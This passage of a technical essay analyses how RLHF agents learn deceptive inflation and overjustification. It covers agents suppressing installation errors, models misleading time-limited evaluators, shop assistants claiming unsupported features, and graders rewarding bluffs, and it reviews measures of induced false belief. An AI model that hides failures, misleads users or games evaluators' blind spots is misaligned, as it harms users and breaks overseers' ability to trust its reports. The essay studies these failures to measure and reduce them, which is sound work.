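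Now suppose that CUDA rarely installs. When p is below 1/3, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Trying with errors suppressed leaves the same log when it fails and a visible success when it doesn't, so it looks better than stopping at any level of suspicion. RLHF can never select the best policy here, as long as success is possible at all. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and a very suspicious user whose p_H is 0.9, the averages are:

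| Policy | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log everything | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, suppress errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The human is suspicious enough that the agent gains nothing by hiding failures, but when it honestly refrains from acting, she also suspects that it is probably hiding one. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because a logged failure looks better to her than silence. In this case of overjustification, her underestimation of the return falls from 5.4 to 0, while the true return falls by 3.5.

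An agent can also hide or advertise events that it did not cause. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an agent sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. The best route from there would reveal the bad start to the human, so the agent takes a worse route that leaves open the possibility of a good start. If the start was good, the agent can have a reason to take a worse route that reveals the good start.

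### When scepticism produces needless reports

In Lang and colleagues' second main example, a log with no errors can mean that an installation succeeded. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors. A verbose setting also records success, but produces a long output that the user would rather not see. Relative to the return for installing Python alone, installing NumPy is worth 5 with the default log and 5 − r with verbose output, where r is now how much the user dislikes the long output. A failed attempt is worth −1.

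If the log shows Python and nothing else, either NumPy installed quietly or the agent never tried. Let p_D be the probability she gives to the quiet success. With an even chance of success and r = 1, the averages for a trusting user and a sceptical one are:

| Policy | True return | Estimate if p_D = 0.9 | Estimate if p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy, log errors only | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
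| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With the trusting user, the agent does best by doing nothing. She credits it with an installation it never attempted, and not attempting one avoids any risk of a visible error. This is deceptive inflation, even though the agent makes no false statement and deletes no message. With the sceptical user, the agent installs NumPy and fills the log to prove it, giving up half a unit of true return.

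The switch comes at p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 0.3 here. The agent never installs NumPy quietly, whatever the level of trust, because stopping produces the same silence without the risk. Lang and colleagues' simulations with an artificial evaluator mostly confirm the two formulas. In the CUDA example, the trained agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula in all but four settings, where the formula predicted stopping but the agent used the verbose log.

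The agent that stops after Python also meets the definition of overjustification, although it has justified nothing. A user whose p_D is 0.9 slightly underestimates a quiet success, by 0.25 on average. If that success never happens, she can't underestimate it, so underestimation and true return both fall. Someone using these two measures to diagnose an agent should look at what it did before relying on the label.

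Overjustification is the less alarming of the two faults. Filan says he rather likes a robot that goes out of its way to keep him informed, since he could use the information to design the next one. Emmons agrees that it need not be a new danger, and accepts that people who won't trust an agent blindly have to give something up to get proof. He also sees it as a counterweight, because an agent that maximises the human's estimate is rewarded for correcting beliefs that are too pessimistic.

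An evaluator might therefore choose how suspicious to be. Filan notes that a person who thinks deception is 80 per cent likely may get an agent that overjustifies, while one who thinks it is 1 per cent likely may get an agent that deceives. Emmons and his co-authors considered letting the evaluator choose strategically how she turns observations into beliefs. This works well when CUDA installs half the time. If she grades every silent log as though a hidden failure were 90 per cent likely, honest logging becomes the best policy, and the trained agent never produces the silent log that she would misjudge. When installation rarely succeeds, the same suspicion causes the pointless attempts described above, and in the NumPy example no degree of suspicion gives the best result. Another approach is to account for her beliefs when learning the reward, which sometimes recovers the best policy in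 these examples.

### What happened with human evaluators

The examples assume that evaluators choose by a simple rule and that training finds the true optimum. Real evaluators and training are messier, so it was unclear whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They did not instruct the models to mislead anyone or design a reward to encourage it.

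One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other came from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they first watched evaluators work, and saw them write an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This comes close to directly rewarding what an evaluator would see.

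Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they judged correct, measured on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | Rise in approval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
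| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first case and 18.3 in the last, while correctness barely improved. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, each false positive is an overestimation error of 1, so the rise is close to the theory's definition of deceptive inflation.

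The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so they relied on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

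In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often, which links the effect to the reward. One limit of the study is that time was the main obstacle for the evaluators, who could have found the truth in the passage or by testing more thoroughly. Another is that the models were small even for 2024. The study showed that the effect can arise under ordinary training, but its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

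### Claims about facts that users cannot see

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the theoretical setting, because the assistant in its main experiment has information the customer lacks. In a simulated shop, the customer sees only prices and asks for a product with a certain feature, while the assistant has a table of product features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the entry blank. They then compared the claims of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction, using another language model to classify the claims.

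| What the table showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model usually told the customer that the product had the feature, whatever the table showed. When the entry is blank, this claim is unsupported but may be true, so the last row is the clearest evidence of false beliefs. The model seems to have retained the facts. The experimenters measured its beliefs by the probabilities it gave to answers to multiple-choice questions, and these beliefs had changed much less than its claims.

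Evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's responses the top rating, but their purchases turned out worse when it misled them. Before RLHF, a response containing a true but misleading statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the study's scale of customer benefit. After RLHF, the loss was 0.89. The loss associated with unsupported claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). These are regression estimates, so they may partly reflect other differences between the conversations. The labels are also uncertain, because people asked to identify the same kinds of misleading language agreed only weakly, though the classifying model matched the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. Still, the result is consistent with a reward for good impressions, since a true but selective answer can please a customer as much as a false one.

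### Bluffing to an automatic grader

Replacing the human evaluator with a program does not remove the problem if the program also has access to only part of what matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) studies models that judge whether code is correct. A model can support a verdict of "buggy" with an input on which the code fails, which a program can check, but no finite set of tests can confirm a verdict of "correct". A grader that rewards "correct" whenever its tests find no bug will also reward that verdict for every faulty program whose bugs the tests miss.

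Suppose answering "correct" always earns 1 and a valid counterexample earns 1.5. If the model's counterexamples work 60 per cent of the time, looking for a bug earns 0.9 on average, while bluffing earns a certain 1. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that honesty survives training if the ratio of the first figure to the second, here 0.9, is above 1. They tested this with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if the model gives the honest verdict at most 20 per cent of the time when the safe answer, the one with the certain reward, is wrong. In the mathematics task the safe answer was "I don't know", so collapse there meant false claims of ignorance. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

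When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. Training makes bluffs more common, but it can also make honest attempts more successful. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first became much less honest and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. To check that improvement was responsible, the experimenters replaced the grader with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model had no reason to make better attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the real grader stayed honest or recovered, while honesty collapsed in all nine with the lottery.

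Raising the reward for finding bugs does not fully solve the problem. By the end of training at a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent. At a ratio of 1.25, they at first stopped reporting bugs almost entirely and were still recovering when training ended. They stopped because "correct" is the right answer for half of the programs, and learning to give it for those also made the models more likely to give it for the faulty ones.

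These experiments used no human evaluators, and the experimenters deliberately rewarded claims they could have checked, so that they could measure the bluffing exactly. The results show how a blind spot in a grader affects training, but not how often real graders have one. They also offer some evidence about what a bluffing model represents. Before training on one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier that could tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. In ten models whose honesty later collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a randomly chosen true claim above a false one 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The models still contained the information needed for an honest answer, but training on the reward had led them to give a dishonest one.

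## Choosing which beliefs to check and measuring how false they are

To penalise an agent for a user's false beliefs, a designer has to decide which beliefs count, what to compare them with, how to measure their falsity numerically, and who supplies the true answer. Each decision affects the reward the agent can get, and some choices let it get the most reward by leaving the user with false beliefs.

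### Which facts to count

The widest scope covers the user's beliefs about every fact in the world. The phone book example that Emmons gave Filan shows the problem with this. If the agent's reward rises whenever it corrects a belief, it would earn more by reading the user a directory of 20,000 names she has never seen than by telling her the truth about a failed CUDA installation, because the directory would correct 20,000 beliefs and the truth about the installation only one.

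Counting only errors about the return, as Lang and colleagues do, avoids this and saves the designer from listing facts, but it also lets mistakes cancel out. Suppose an agent had to back up a user's photos and documents, each worth 3 to her, and saved only the documents. If she believes that it saved only the photos, her estimate of the return is exactly right, but she may then delete the photos from her laptop.

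A designer could instead count a false belief only when it leads someone to act worse. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, describe Sam, who is selling a house, and Luca, who has to decide whether to attend a showing. They measure deception by Luca's *regret*:

regret = average reward from acting on the earlier belief − average reward from acting on the belief after hearing Sam

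Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive and "altruistic" if it is negative. (The printed formula reverses the two terms, but the surrounding text requires this order.) The reward can measure either how well the decision turns out for Luca (the task reward) or how accurate Luca's beliefs are. The choice matters a great deal, because under the task reward, the medical assistant whose lie gets a patient to accept a worthwhile treatment counts as altruistic.

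People's judgements of deceptiveness correlate more strongly with effects on beliefs than with effects on outcomes. The same researchers asked 50 users to rate ten scenarios in each of three situations. For the house sale, the ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with belief regret, 0.34 with task regret, and 0.70 with a regression that combined the two. Belief regret also had the higher correlation for a nutrition consultation and for small talk between colleagues, but the combination reached only 0.37 and 0.48 respectively. The paper does not settle whether a statement is deceptive if it makes the listener's beliefs slightly worse overall but improves the ones that affect the task.

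The remaining option is to write a list of the beliefs to check. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a house by five yes-or-no features: whether it is big, has a garage, stands in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has a backyard. Anyone can inspect such a list and object to what it leaves out. Its weakness is that beliefs about different facts are connected. In one of the paper's examples, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. If the list includes bathrooms but not bedrooms, this remark improves the seller's score. A lie can also lead to a true belief, as when a buyer who is told that a small house is big correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. The experiments left out such connections because human annotators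 would have found them hard to judge.

For the installation agent, a reasonable list would cover whatever could change the user's next decision or reveal a failure to her, such as whether CUDA works and whether the agent suppressed any errors. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, similarly counts only "material" misrepresentations, in conversations where the answers can affect what people rely on or decide.

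### The belief to compare against

Whether inaction counts as deceptive depends on the baseline. A user's ignorance of what is in the phone book is not evidence against an agent that never mentioned it, but an agent's silence about a failed installation may count against it.

Suppose CUDA has failed, and before hearing from the agent, the user assigns a probability of 0.5 to CUDA working. An honest report lowers this probability to 0. If the agent mentions only that the drivers work and that the log contains no errors, the probability rises to 0.8. Silence raises it to 0.6, because she expects to hear about failures. Her error here is the probability she assigns to the wrong answer. The table shows how far this error is above or below three possible baselines.

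| What the agent does | Her belief that CUDA works | Compared with her prior belief | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Says nothing | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Reports only the good news | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

The prior belief is the easiest baseline to measure, since an experimenter can ask for it. Abdulhai and colleagues use it in the 2024 definition, under which Sam deceives Luca if Luca would have done better without the conversation. But if the user had started out certain that CUDA works, no statement could have raised her error, and an agent that confirmed her mistake would receive no penalty. Most accounts of deception include keeping someone in a false belief as well as causing one, and *ASSERT* explicitly counts a misrepresentation that a system sustains over several turns.

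If the agent is compared with inaction, it incurs no penalty for silence. That suits a bystander, but hardly an agent whose job includes reporting what it did. Comparing it with the optimal policy heavily penalises silence about a failure, but a designer who knew that policy would have little need to train an agent. Filan adds that the optimal policy might tell him many things that are hard to convey, and an ordinary trained agent would then count as deceptive for falling short of it. Emmons agrees that a more modest reference policy could be sensible. He and his co-authors considered publishing their definition as a template that would accept any reference policy, but they decided that the choice changed the definition's meaning too much and that people could too easily choose the wrong one.

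The baseline that Emmons and colleagues use for interference excludes any report that would require the user to give something up.

In every column of the table, the honest report beats silence by 0.6, and silence beats the selective report by 0.2. Subtracting a baseline that the agent cannot influence shifts all its scores equally, so its incentives don't change. The baseline matters when the designer penalises only increases in error. The penalty for silence is then 0.1, 0 or 0.6, depending on the column. Penalising only increases also removes the reason to read out the phone book, because the agent gets no reward for reducing the user's error below the baseline.

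### Turning a false belief into a number

Let φ be the truth about one fact, 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the probability the user gives to its holding. Three common measures of her error are:

- absolute error: |φ − b|
- squared error: (φ − b)²
- log score: −ln b if φ = 1, and −ln(1 − b) if φ = 0

Absolute error, squared error and the log score are all zero when the user is certain of the truth. They differ in how much more they penalise being mostly wrong than being unsure. A user who gives the wrong answer a probability of 5/6 has 1.7 times the absolute error of one who gives it 1/2, but 2.8 times the squared error and 2.6 times the log score. A designer who thinks that not knowing Estonia's capital differs in kind from believing that it is Riga has some reason to prefer squared error or the log score.

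A more serious difference appears when the agent itself is unsure. Suppose an update will install correctly on the user's machine with a probability of 0.7. Her average absolute error is

0.7(1 − b) + 0.3b = 0.7 − 0.4b

which falls steadily as b rises and is least at b = 1. The agent therefore does better by persuading her that the update is certain to work than by telling her the odds. Her average squared error is

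0.7(1 − b)² + 0.3b² = 0.21 + (b − 0.7)²

which is least at b = 0.7, the correct probability.

| Her belief that the update will work | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Statisticians call a score *proper* if a forecaster who wants the best average score should report exactly the probabilities she believes. Squared error and the log score are proper, and absolute error is not. When a designer applies a proper score to the user's belief, the agent does best by passing on its own uncertainty. Whether the score is proper matters for forecasts and other questions on which the agent has only partial evidence, which make up much of what people ask. It makes no difference if the agent knows the fact for certain, because all the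 measures are then smallest when b = φ.

The log score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so one badly estimated belief can outweigh everything else in the agent's objective. Restricting b to between 0.01 and 0.99 caps the penalty at about 4.6. Squared error never exceeds 1, even without this restriction.

Squared error also separates ignorance from false belief. If facts of a certain kind hold with frequency q, the average squared error of a user who gives them probability b is

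q(1 − q) + (b − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when her belief fits the evidence perfectly, and the second is miscalibration. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and she gives success a probability of 0.5, her average error is 0.25, all of it uncertainty. If she gives it 0.9, her average error is 0.41, of which 0.16 is miscalibration. A designer who wants to allow interference that leaves the user calibrated could penalise only the second term. But estimating q takes many similar cases, and a summary of one installation provides only one.

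### Five measures of deception in dialogue

In their 2025 study, Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures on conversations between two language models. One model had private information and a goal, and the other was an unsuspecting listener. The tasks were selling a house, advising a patient on nutrition, raising money for a charity and bargaining over books, hats and balls. A further model acted as judge, with access to the true facts. For a conversation in which the speaker makes n utterances, the measures are:

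- *Deception count*: the share of utterances that the judge calls deceptive.
- *Deception rating*: the judge's average rating of how deceptive each utterance is, from 1 to 5.
- *Falsehood count*: the share of utterances in which the judge finds false information.
- *Deceptive regret*: (1/n) Σₜ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖₁
- *Belief misalignment*: (1/n) (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)

Here φ is a list of k facts and bₜ is the listener's beliefs about them after the speaker's t-th utterance. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all k facts. Deceptive regret now measures how far the listener's beliefs moved, towards the truth or away from it, and no longer depends on her reward. Belief misalignment is the change in her total absolute error relative to her prior belief, divided by the number of utterances.

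Belief misalignment and deceptive regret can give very different results, as one of the paper's examples shows. A house is big, quiet and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The buyer initially believes it has all five features, so two of her beliefs are false. The seller answers every question truthfully, and by the end all her beliefs are correct. With three belief updates, belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. But the judge recorded two, three and one changes of belief in those updates, so deceptive regret is 6/3 = 2, near the top of its usual range for this task. By that measure, an honest seller looks very deceptive for correcting a buyer's mistaken beliefs.

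To see which measure best matches human opinion, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Deception count | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | 0.584 |

The measures based on the listener's beliefs scored higher than those based on the speaker's words, which supports penalising effects on beliefs. The ranking is less certain than the three decimal places suggest. If the 60 dialogues were a random sample, a 95 per cent interval for the top score would be roughly 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the scores for deceptive regret and, barely, the deception count.

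A language model estimates the beliefs in these formulas, and the experimenters asked it to answer with a single whole number, so every belief in the worked examples is 0 or 1. Absolute and squared error are then identical, and a listener who is 70 per cent sure is recorded the same way as one who is certain. Replacing the absolute differences with squared ones would not make the measure proper unless the model also gave probabilities.

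A charity example in the appendix shows how much depends on these estimates. The charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks the team of staff and volunteers it might be expected to have, and the fundraiser avoids both subjects. The deception count is 0 because no utterance is false, while belief misalignment is 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues present this as an example of their measure detecting deception by omission. But according to the printed list of beliefs, the donor already held both false beliefs before the conversation began, so they cancel out of the formula. The 0.25 comes entirely from the last reading, in which the donor starts to believe that the charity has high administrative costs and stops believing in its planned kitchen in Kenya, which the fundraiser promotes throughout. An error by the judge seems more likely than deception. In the nutrition example, the first reply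 deals only with protein, yet the patient's recorded beliefs after it exactly match her stated preferences, as if the judge had confused what she wants with what she thinks.

Dividing by n, the number of utterances, also means that an agent penalised on this average could reduce its penalty by talking more. A seller who gives a well-informed buyer two false beliefs in four utterances has a raw score of 0.5. If the seller then adds six utterances of small talk, the score falls to 0.2, though the buyer is just as badly misled.

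### What a score of 0.5 means

The raw belief misalignment score ranges from −k/n to k/n, where 0 means no change, but the published scores range from 0 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues refer the reader to Appendix A.11 for details, but the appendix rewrites the formula as a sum of per-utterance changes and gives no rule for converting the scores.

The natural conversion stretches the full range evenly, which gives

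score = 1/2 + (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / 2k

The number of utterances cancels, which would also solve the problem with small talk. A score of 0.5 then means that the listener was as wrong at the end as at the start, and in a task with five facts, 0.6 means that she ended with one more false belief than she started with. Eight models, given no instruction to deceive, averaged 0.41 across four tasks. On this conversion, they left their listeners closer to the truth on average, by about 0.9 of a fact in a task with five. Of the 32 averages, one for each model on each task, only 8 exceed 0.5.

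According to another appendix, raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers normalised them later. If they stretched this narrower range to fit 0 to 1, a score of 0.67 would mean no change. Only one of the eight models scored that high on the house task.

Some of the published numbers may come from a different formula. In a worked example about a laptop, the customer ends up wrong about three features out of five, and the paper gives a score of 0.6, which looks like the share of beliefs that are false at the end. The raw formula cannot produce 0.6, because the agent replies seven times and three new errors would give at most 3/7, or 0.43. The project's web page, *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, likewise describes models trained with RLHF as up to 43 per cent "away from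 the truth on average", which would fit a distance from the truth but not a change in that distance.

The human ratings are some evidence against the more favourable reading, that most conversations corrected the listener. If they had, large changes in belief would have gone with low ratings of deceptiveness, but deceptive regret correlated strongly and positively with those ratings. However, the 60 rated dialogues may have differed from the rest.

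If the conversion preserves order, readers can still tell from the measure which of two models misleads listeners more on the same task, but not how much either one misleads them until the zero point is known. The paper's other headline figure, that models deceive in about 26 per cent of turns, appears to be unaffected because it matches the average of the four deception counts. That figure depends on the judge's opinion of single utterances. A designer can avoid the confusion by reporting the raw change in error, with zero for no change.

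### Where the true answer comes from

All these measures need a value for φ. In a simulated world the designer writes the facts down, so the values are certain and take no effort to obtain, but they may conflict with what the model has learned about the real world. The nutrition task's general description says that omitting all carbohydrates does not boost energy, but the worked conversation stipulates that it does, so the nutritionist's warning that cutting them out can cause a loss of energy counts against the speaker. An agent trained on stipulated facts learns to be accurate about its scenario, and whether this carries over to real advice is an open question.

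Outside a simulation, the designer can restrict the penalty to facts that somebody has checked. *ASSERT* has auditors fix a "reference basis" before scoring, consisting of documents, tool outputs and other materials that they will treat as true. They use the transcript as evidence of what the system said, but not of what happened, and they count a user's assertion as true only if the scenario designates it as true. For the installation agent, a test program that runs a computation on the graphics chip could show whether CUDA works. This approach helps less with questions such as whether a long report represents its sources fairly.

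Human evaluators can judge such questions, but relying on them reintroduces partial observability. If an evaluator sees only the same log as the user and reasons as she does, they will hold the same belief about a hidden failure, and the measured error will be zero. The penalty has an effect only where the evaluator knows something that the user doesn't.

The agent often knows the most, since it ran the commands. But if φ comes from the agent's statements, the agent can tell the user and the scorer the same falsehood and avoid the penalty. Using the agent's knowledge would require a way to find out what it believes, rather than what it finds useful to report.

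### Truthfulness, honesty and latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that are hidden ("latent") from the people asking. Extra sensors do not always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that navigates with laser range measurements. Its operator receives the same data but cannot interpret it, so the drone may have a much better idea than its operator of what is ahead.

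Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes repeat a mistaken offside call. An agent that has the information can still give an honest but false answer if its model of the world is wrong, like a referee who overrules perfectly reliable linesmen in the mistaken belief that they have taken bribes.

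An agent that avoids both failings is honest exactly when it is truthful, provided that its observations are enough to determine the right answer and it is capable enough to have learned an accurate model of its environment. Rewarding true answers then amounts to rewarding honest ones. The incentive to be honest holds more widely, because an agent that earns 1 for each true answer and 0 otherwise does best by giving its best guess, even when that guess may be wrong.

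An honest answer in this sense can still leave the user with a poor belief. If the agent thinks that an update has a 70 per cent chance of working, "it will work" is its honest best guess. A user who fully believes this has b = 1 and an average squared error of 0.30, whereas b = 0.7 would have given 0.21. Friedl and colleagues chose to study plain assertions because language models mostly make plain assertions. A designer who scores beliefs with a proper scoring rule asks for more than this kind of honesty.

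Research on auctions and forecasting has produced ways to make revealing private information profitable. They work because people are rewarded in the same situation in which they reveal the information. For example, a bidder who states a true valuation in a well-designed auction gets the object when that valuation wins. A deployed agent usually receives no reward for its answers, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

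### How a penalty comes to reward the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the designer puts an evaluator's verdict, e, in the place of the truth. The agent has written a faulty program, so the true answer to "is it correct?" is φ = 0, but the agent can tell that evaluators approve programs of this kind with probability a. If the user gives the program a probability b of being correct, her average measured absolute error is

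a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = a + (1 − 2a)b

When a is below 1/2, the measured error is lowest at b = 0, so the agent does best by letting her know that the program is faulty. If a is above 1/2, the error is lowest at b = 1, and the agent does best by convincing her that the program is correct. In Wen and colleagues' tests, readers approved about 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. At that rate, telling the truth would give a measured error of 0.65 and a convincing falsehood 0.35, so the agent would be penalised less for misleading her.

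With squared error the best belief is b = a, so the damage grows gradually. If a is 65 per cent, the agent would aim to leave her 65 per cent sure of something false. But squared error does worse than absolute error when the evaluator's mistakes are rare and random, so neither measure is best for every kind of evaluator. If evaluators get 10 per cent of verdicts wrong for no reason the agent can predict, absolute error still favours full belief in a true fact, while squared error favours a belief of 0.9.

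Friedl and colleagues prove a corresponding result for question answering. An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that every fully capable agent is then dishonest and acts as an *evaluation simulator*, giving the answer the evaluator will accept. More capable agents make this worse because they predict the verdict better. Mistakes that the agent cannot predict may leave the incentive for honesty intact.

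Their main theorem covers feedback that contains no mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An agent could fit these data perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would conclude. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which the training data do not include. If the training method does not favour one agent over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. Testing the agent on more examples that the engineer can label correctly would not expose the difference.

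The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to methods that use other grounds to choose between equally successful agents, such as examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest such methods for further work. They make the developers' task easier by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world.

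The result about learnable mistakes and the result that honesty and truthfulness coincide also assume that the agent's answers affect nothing in its environment except its own reward. The installation agent violates this assumption because its report decides whether the user runs her experiment, so neither result strictly applies to it. The main theorem does not need this assumption. It requires only that two goals agree wherever the designer can check the answer and disagree somewhere else.

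## Building a model of what the human believes

Every measure of false belief compares the truth with b, the probability that the user assigns to a fact. A training run can include millions of logs and reports, too many to ask a person what she believes after each one. The designer therefore needs a belief model, a rule that estimates b from what the user has seen. The options range from a complete theory of how she reasons to a questionnaire. A model that makes more assumptions needs less data from people, but its estimates go wrong where those assumptions are false.

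### A Bayesian observer

The most demanding assumption is that the user is an ideal reasoner. The designer has to supply the chance of each event, the observation each event produces, and a prior over the policies the agent might have. Her belief in a state s after an observation o is then

P(s | o) ∝ Σ P(π) P(s, o | π)

The sum runs over every policy π that she considers possible, and ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The installation user reasoned this way in giving a hidden failure a probability of 1/6 after a silent log.

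This model needs almost no data about people except the prior, but its result depends mostly on that prior. The warier user reached 0.75 from the same log. Emmons and colleagues show that a user can be calibrated without knowing the agent's exact policy, as long as her prior over policies is calibrated. If the agent is still learning, she can stay calibrated by knowing its first policy, the rule by which training changes it and how the environment works. Few users know any of this, though a developer could help by publishing how often an agent hid failures in tests.

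A prior can also leave out policies that the user has never considered. If it has never occurred to her that an agent might suppress errors, P(π) is 0 for any policy that does so. No number of silent logs will raise it, and she will conclude each time that the agent never tried.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a general form of this blind spot. In its framework, the simplest agents model nobody, the next level models the simplest agents, and so on. An observer cannot correctly infer the intentions of an agent that reasons at a higher level than her own, because none of the agents she can model behaves like it. The other agent can predict her inferences and choose actions that she will misread. Alon and colleagues therefore have the observer check the other agent's behaviour against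 what she expected. If it differs too much, she stops relying on her inferences and acts defensively, for instance by quitting a game and accepting a loss. In their simulations, this reduced exploitation. Real users may also sense that something is wrong before they can say what, and a purely Bayesian model would then overestimate how long an agent can keep misleading them.

### A trusting listener

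A much simpler model describes someone who mostly believes what she hears. In their 2025 study of dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues break each utterance into claims about yes-or-no features, such as whether a house has a garage. The listener assumes that each claim is true with probability 1 − ε and learns nothing from an omission. If she gives a feature probability b and the speaker claims that the house has it, her new belief is

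b′ = (1 − ε)b / ((1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b))

With ε = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the buyer's updated belief is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. She doubted that there was a garage and now thinks there probably is one. A false claim changes her belief as much as a true one. In either case, the claim multiplies her odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here, and takes them from 1:4 to 9:4.

The designer needs her starting belief and a value for ε, and can get both from a small survey. If hearing a claim moves people from 0.2 to 0.5 on average, it has multiplied their odds by 4, so ε is 0.2. People probably trust some kinds of claim more than others, so each kind may need its own value of ε.

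The formula wrongly treats a repeated claim as new, independent evidence. Saying "it has a garage" a second time would raise the buyer's belief to 0.95, and a third time would raise it to 0.99. Counting each claim only once fixes this.

Omissions are harder to model. In the earlier example of a failed CUDA installation, a report that mentioned only the working drivers and the clean log raised the user's belief that CUDA was installed from 0.5 to 0.8. The trusting-listener model leaves it at 0.5, because the report contains no claim about CUDA. If an agent is penalised only for the false beliefs this model predicts, it can mislead the user with true statements and receive no penalty.

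The designer could let silence count as evidence. A buyer who thinks that sellers mention a garage 90 per cent of the time when there is one, and never when there isn't, should lower their probability of a garage from 0.5 to 0.09 when the seller doesn't mention one. But the model then contains an assumption about the speaker's policy, so the designer again has to estimate a prior.

Emmons and colleagues define a similar kind of trust in observations. A person "observes naively" if she acts in the way that would be best if the assistant never interfered with what she sees. When a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't consider that the assistant may have changed the reading to tell her something.

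### The belief depends on the agent and the agent on the belief

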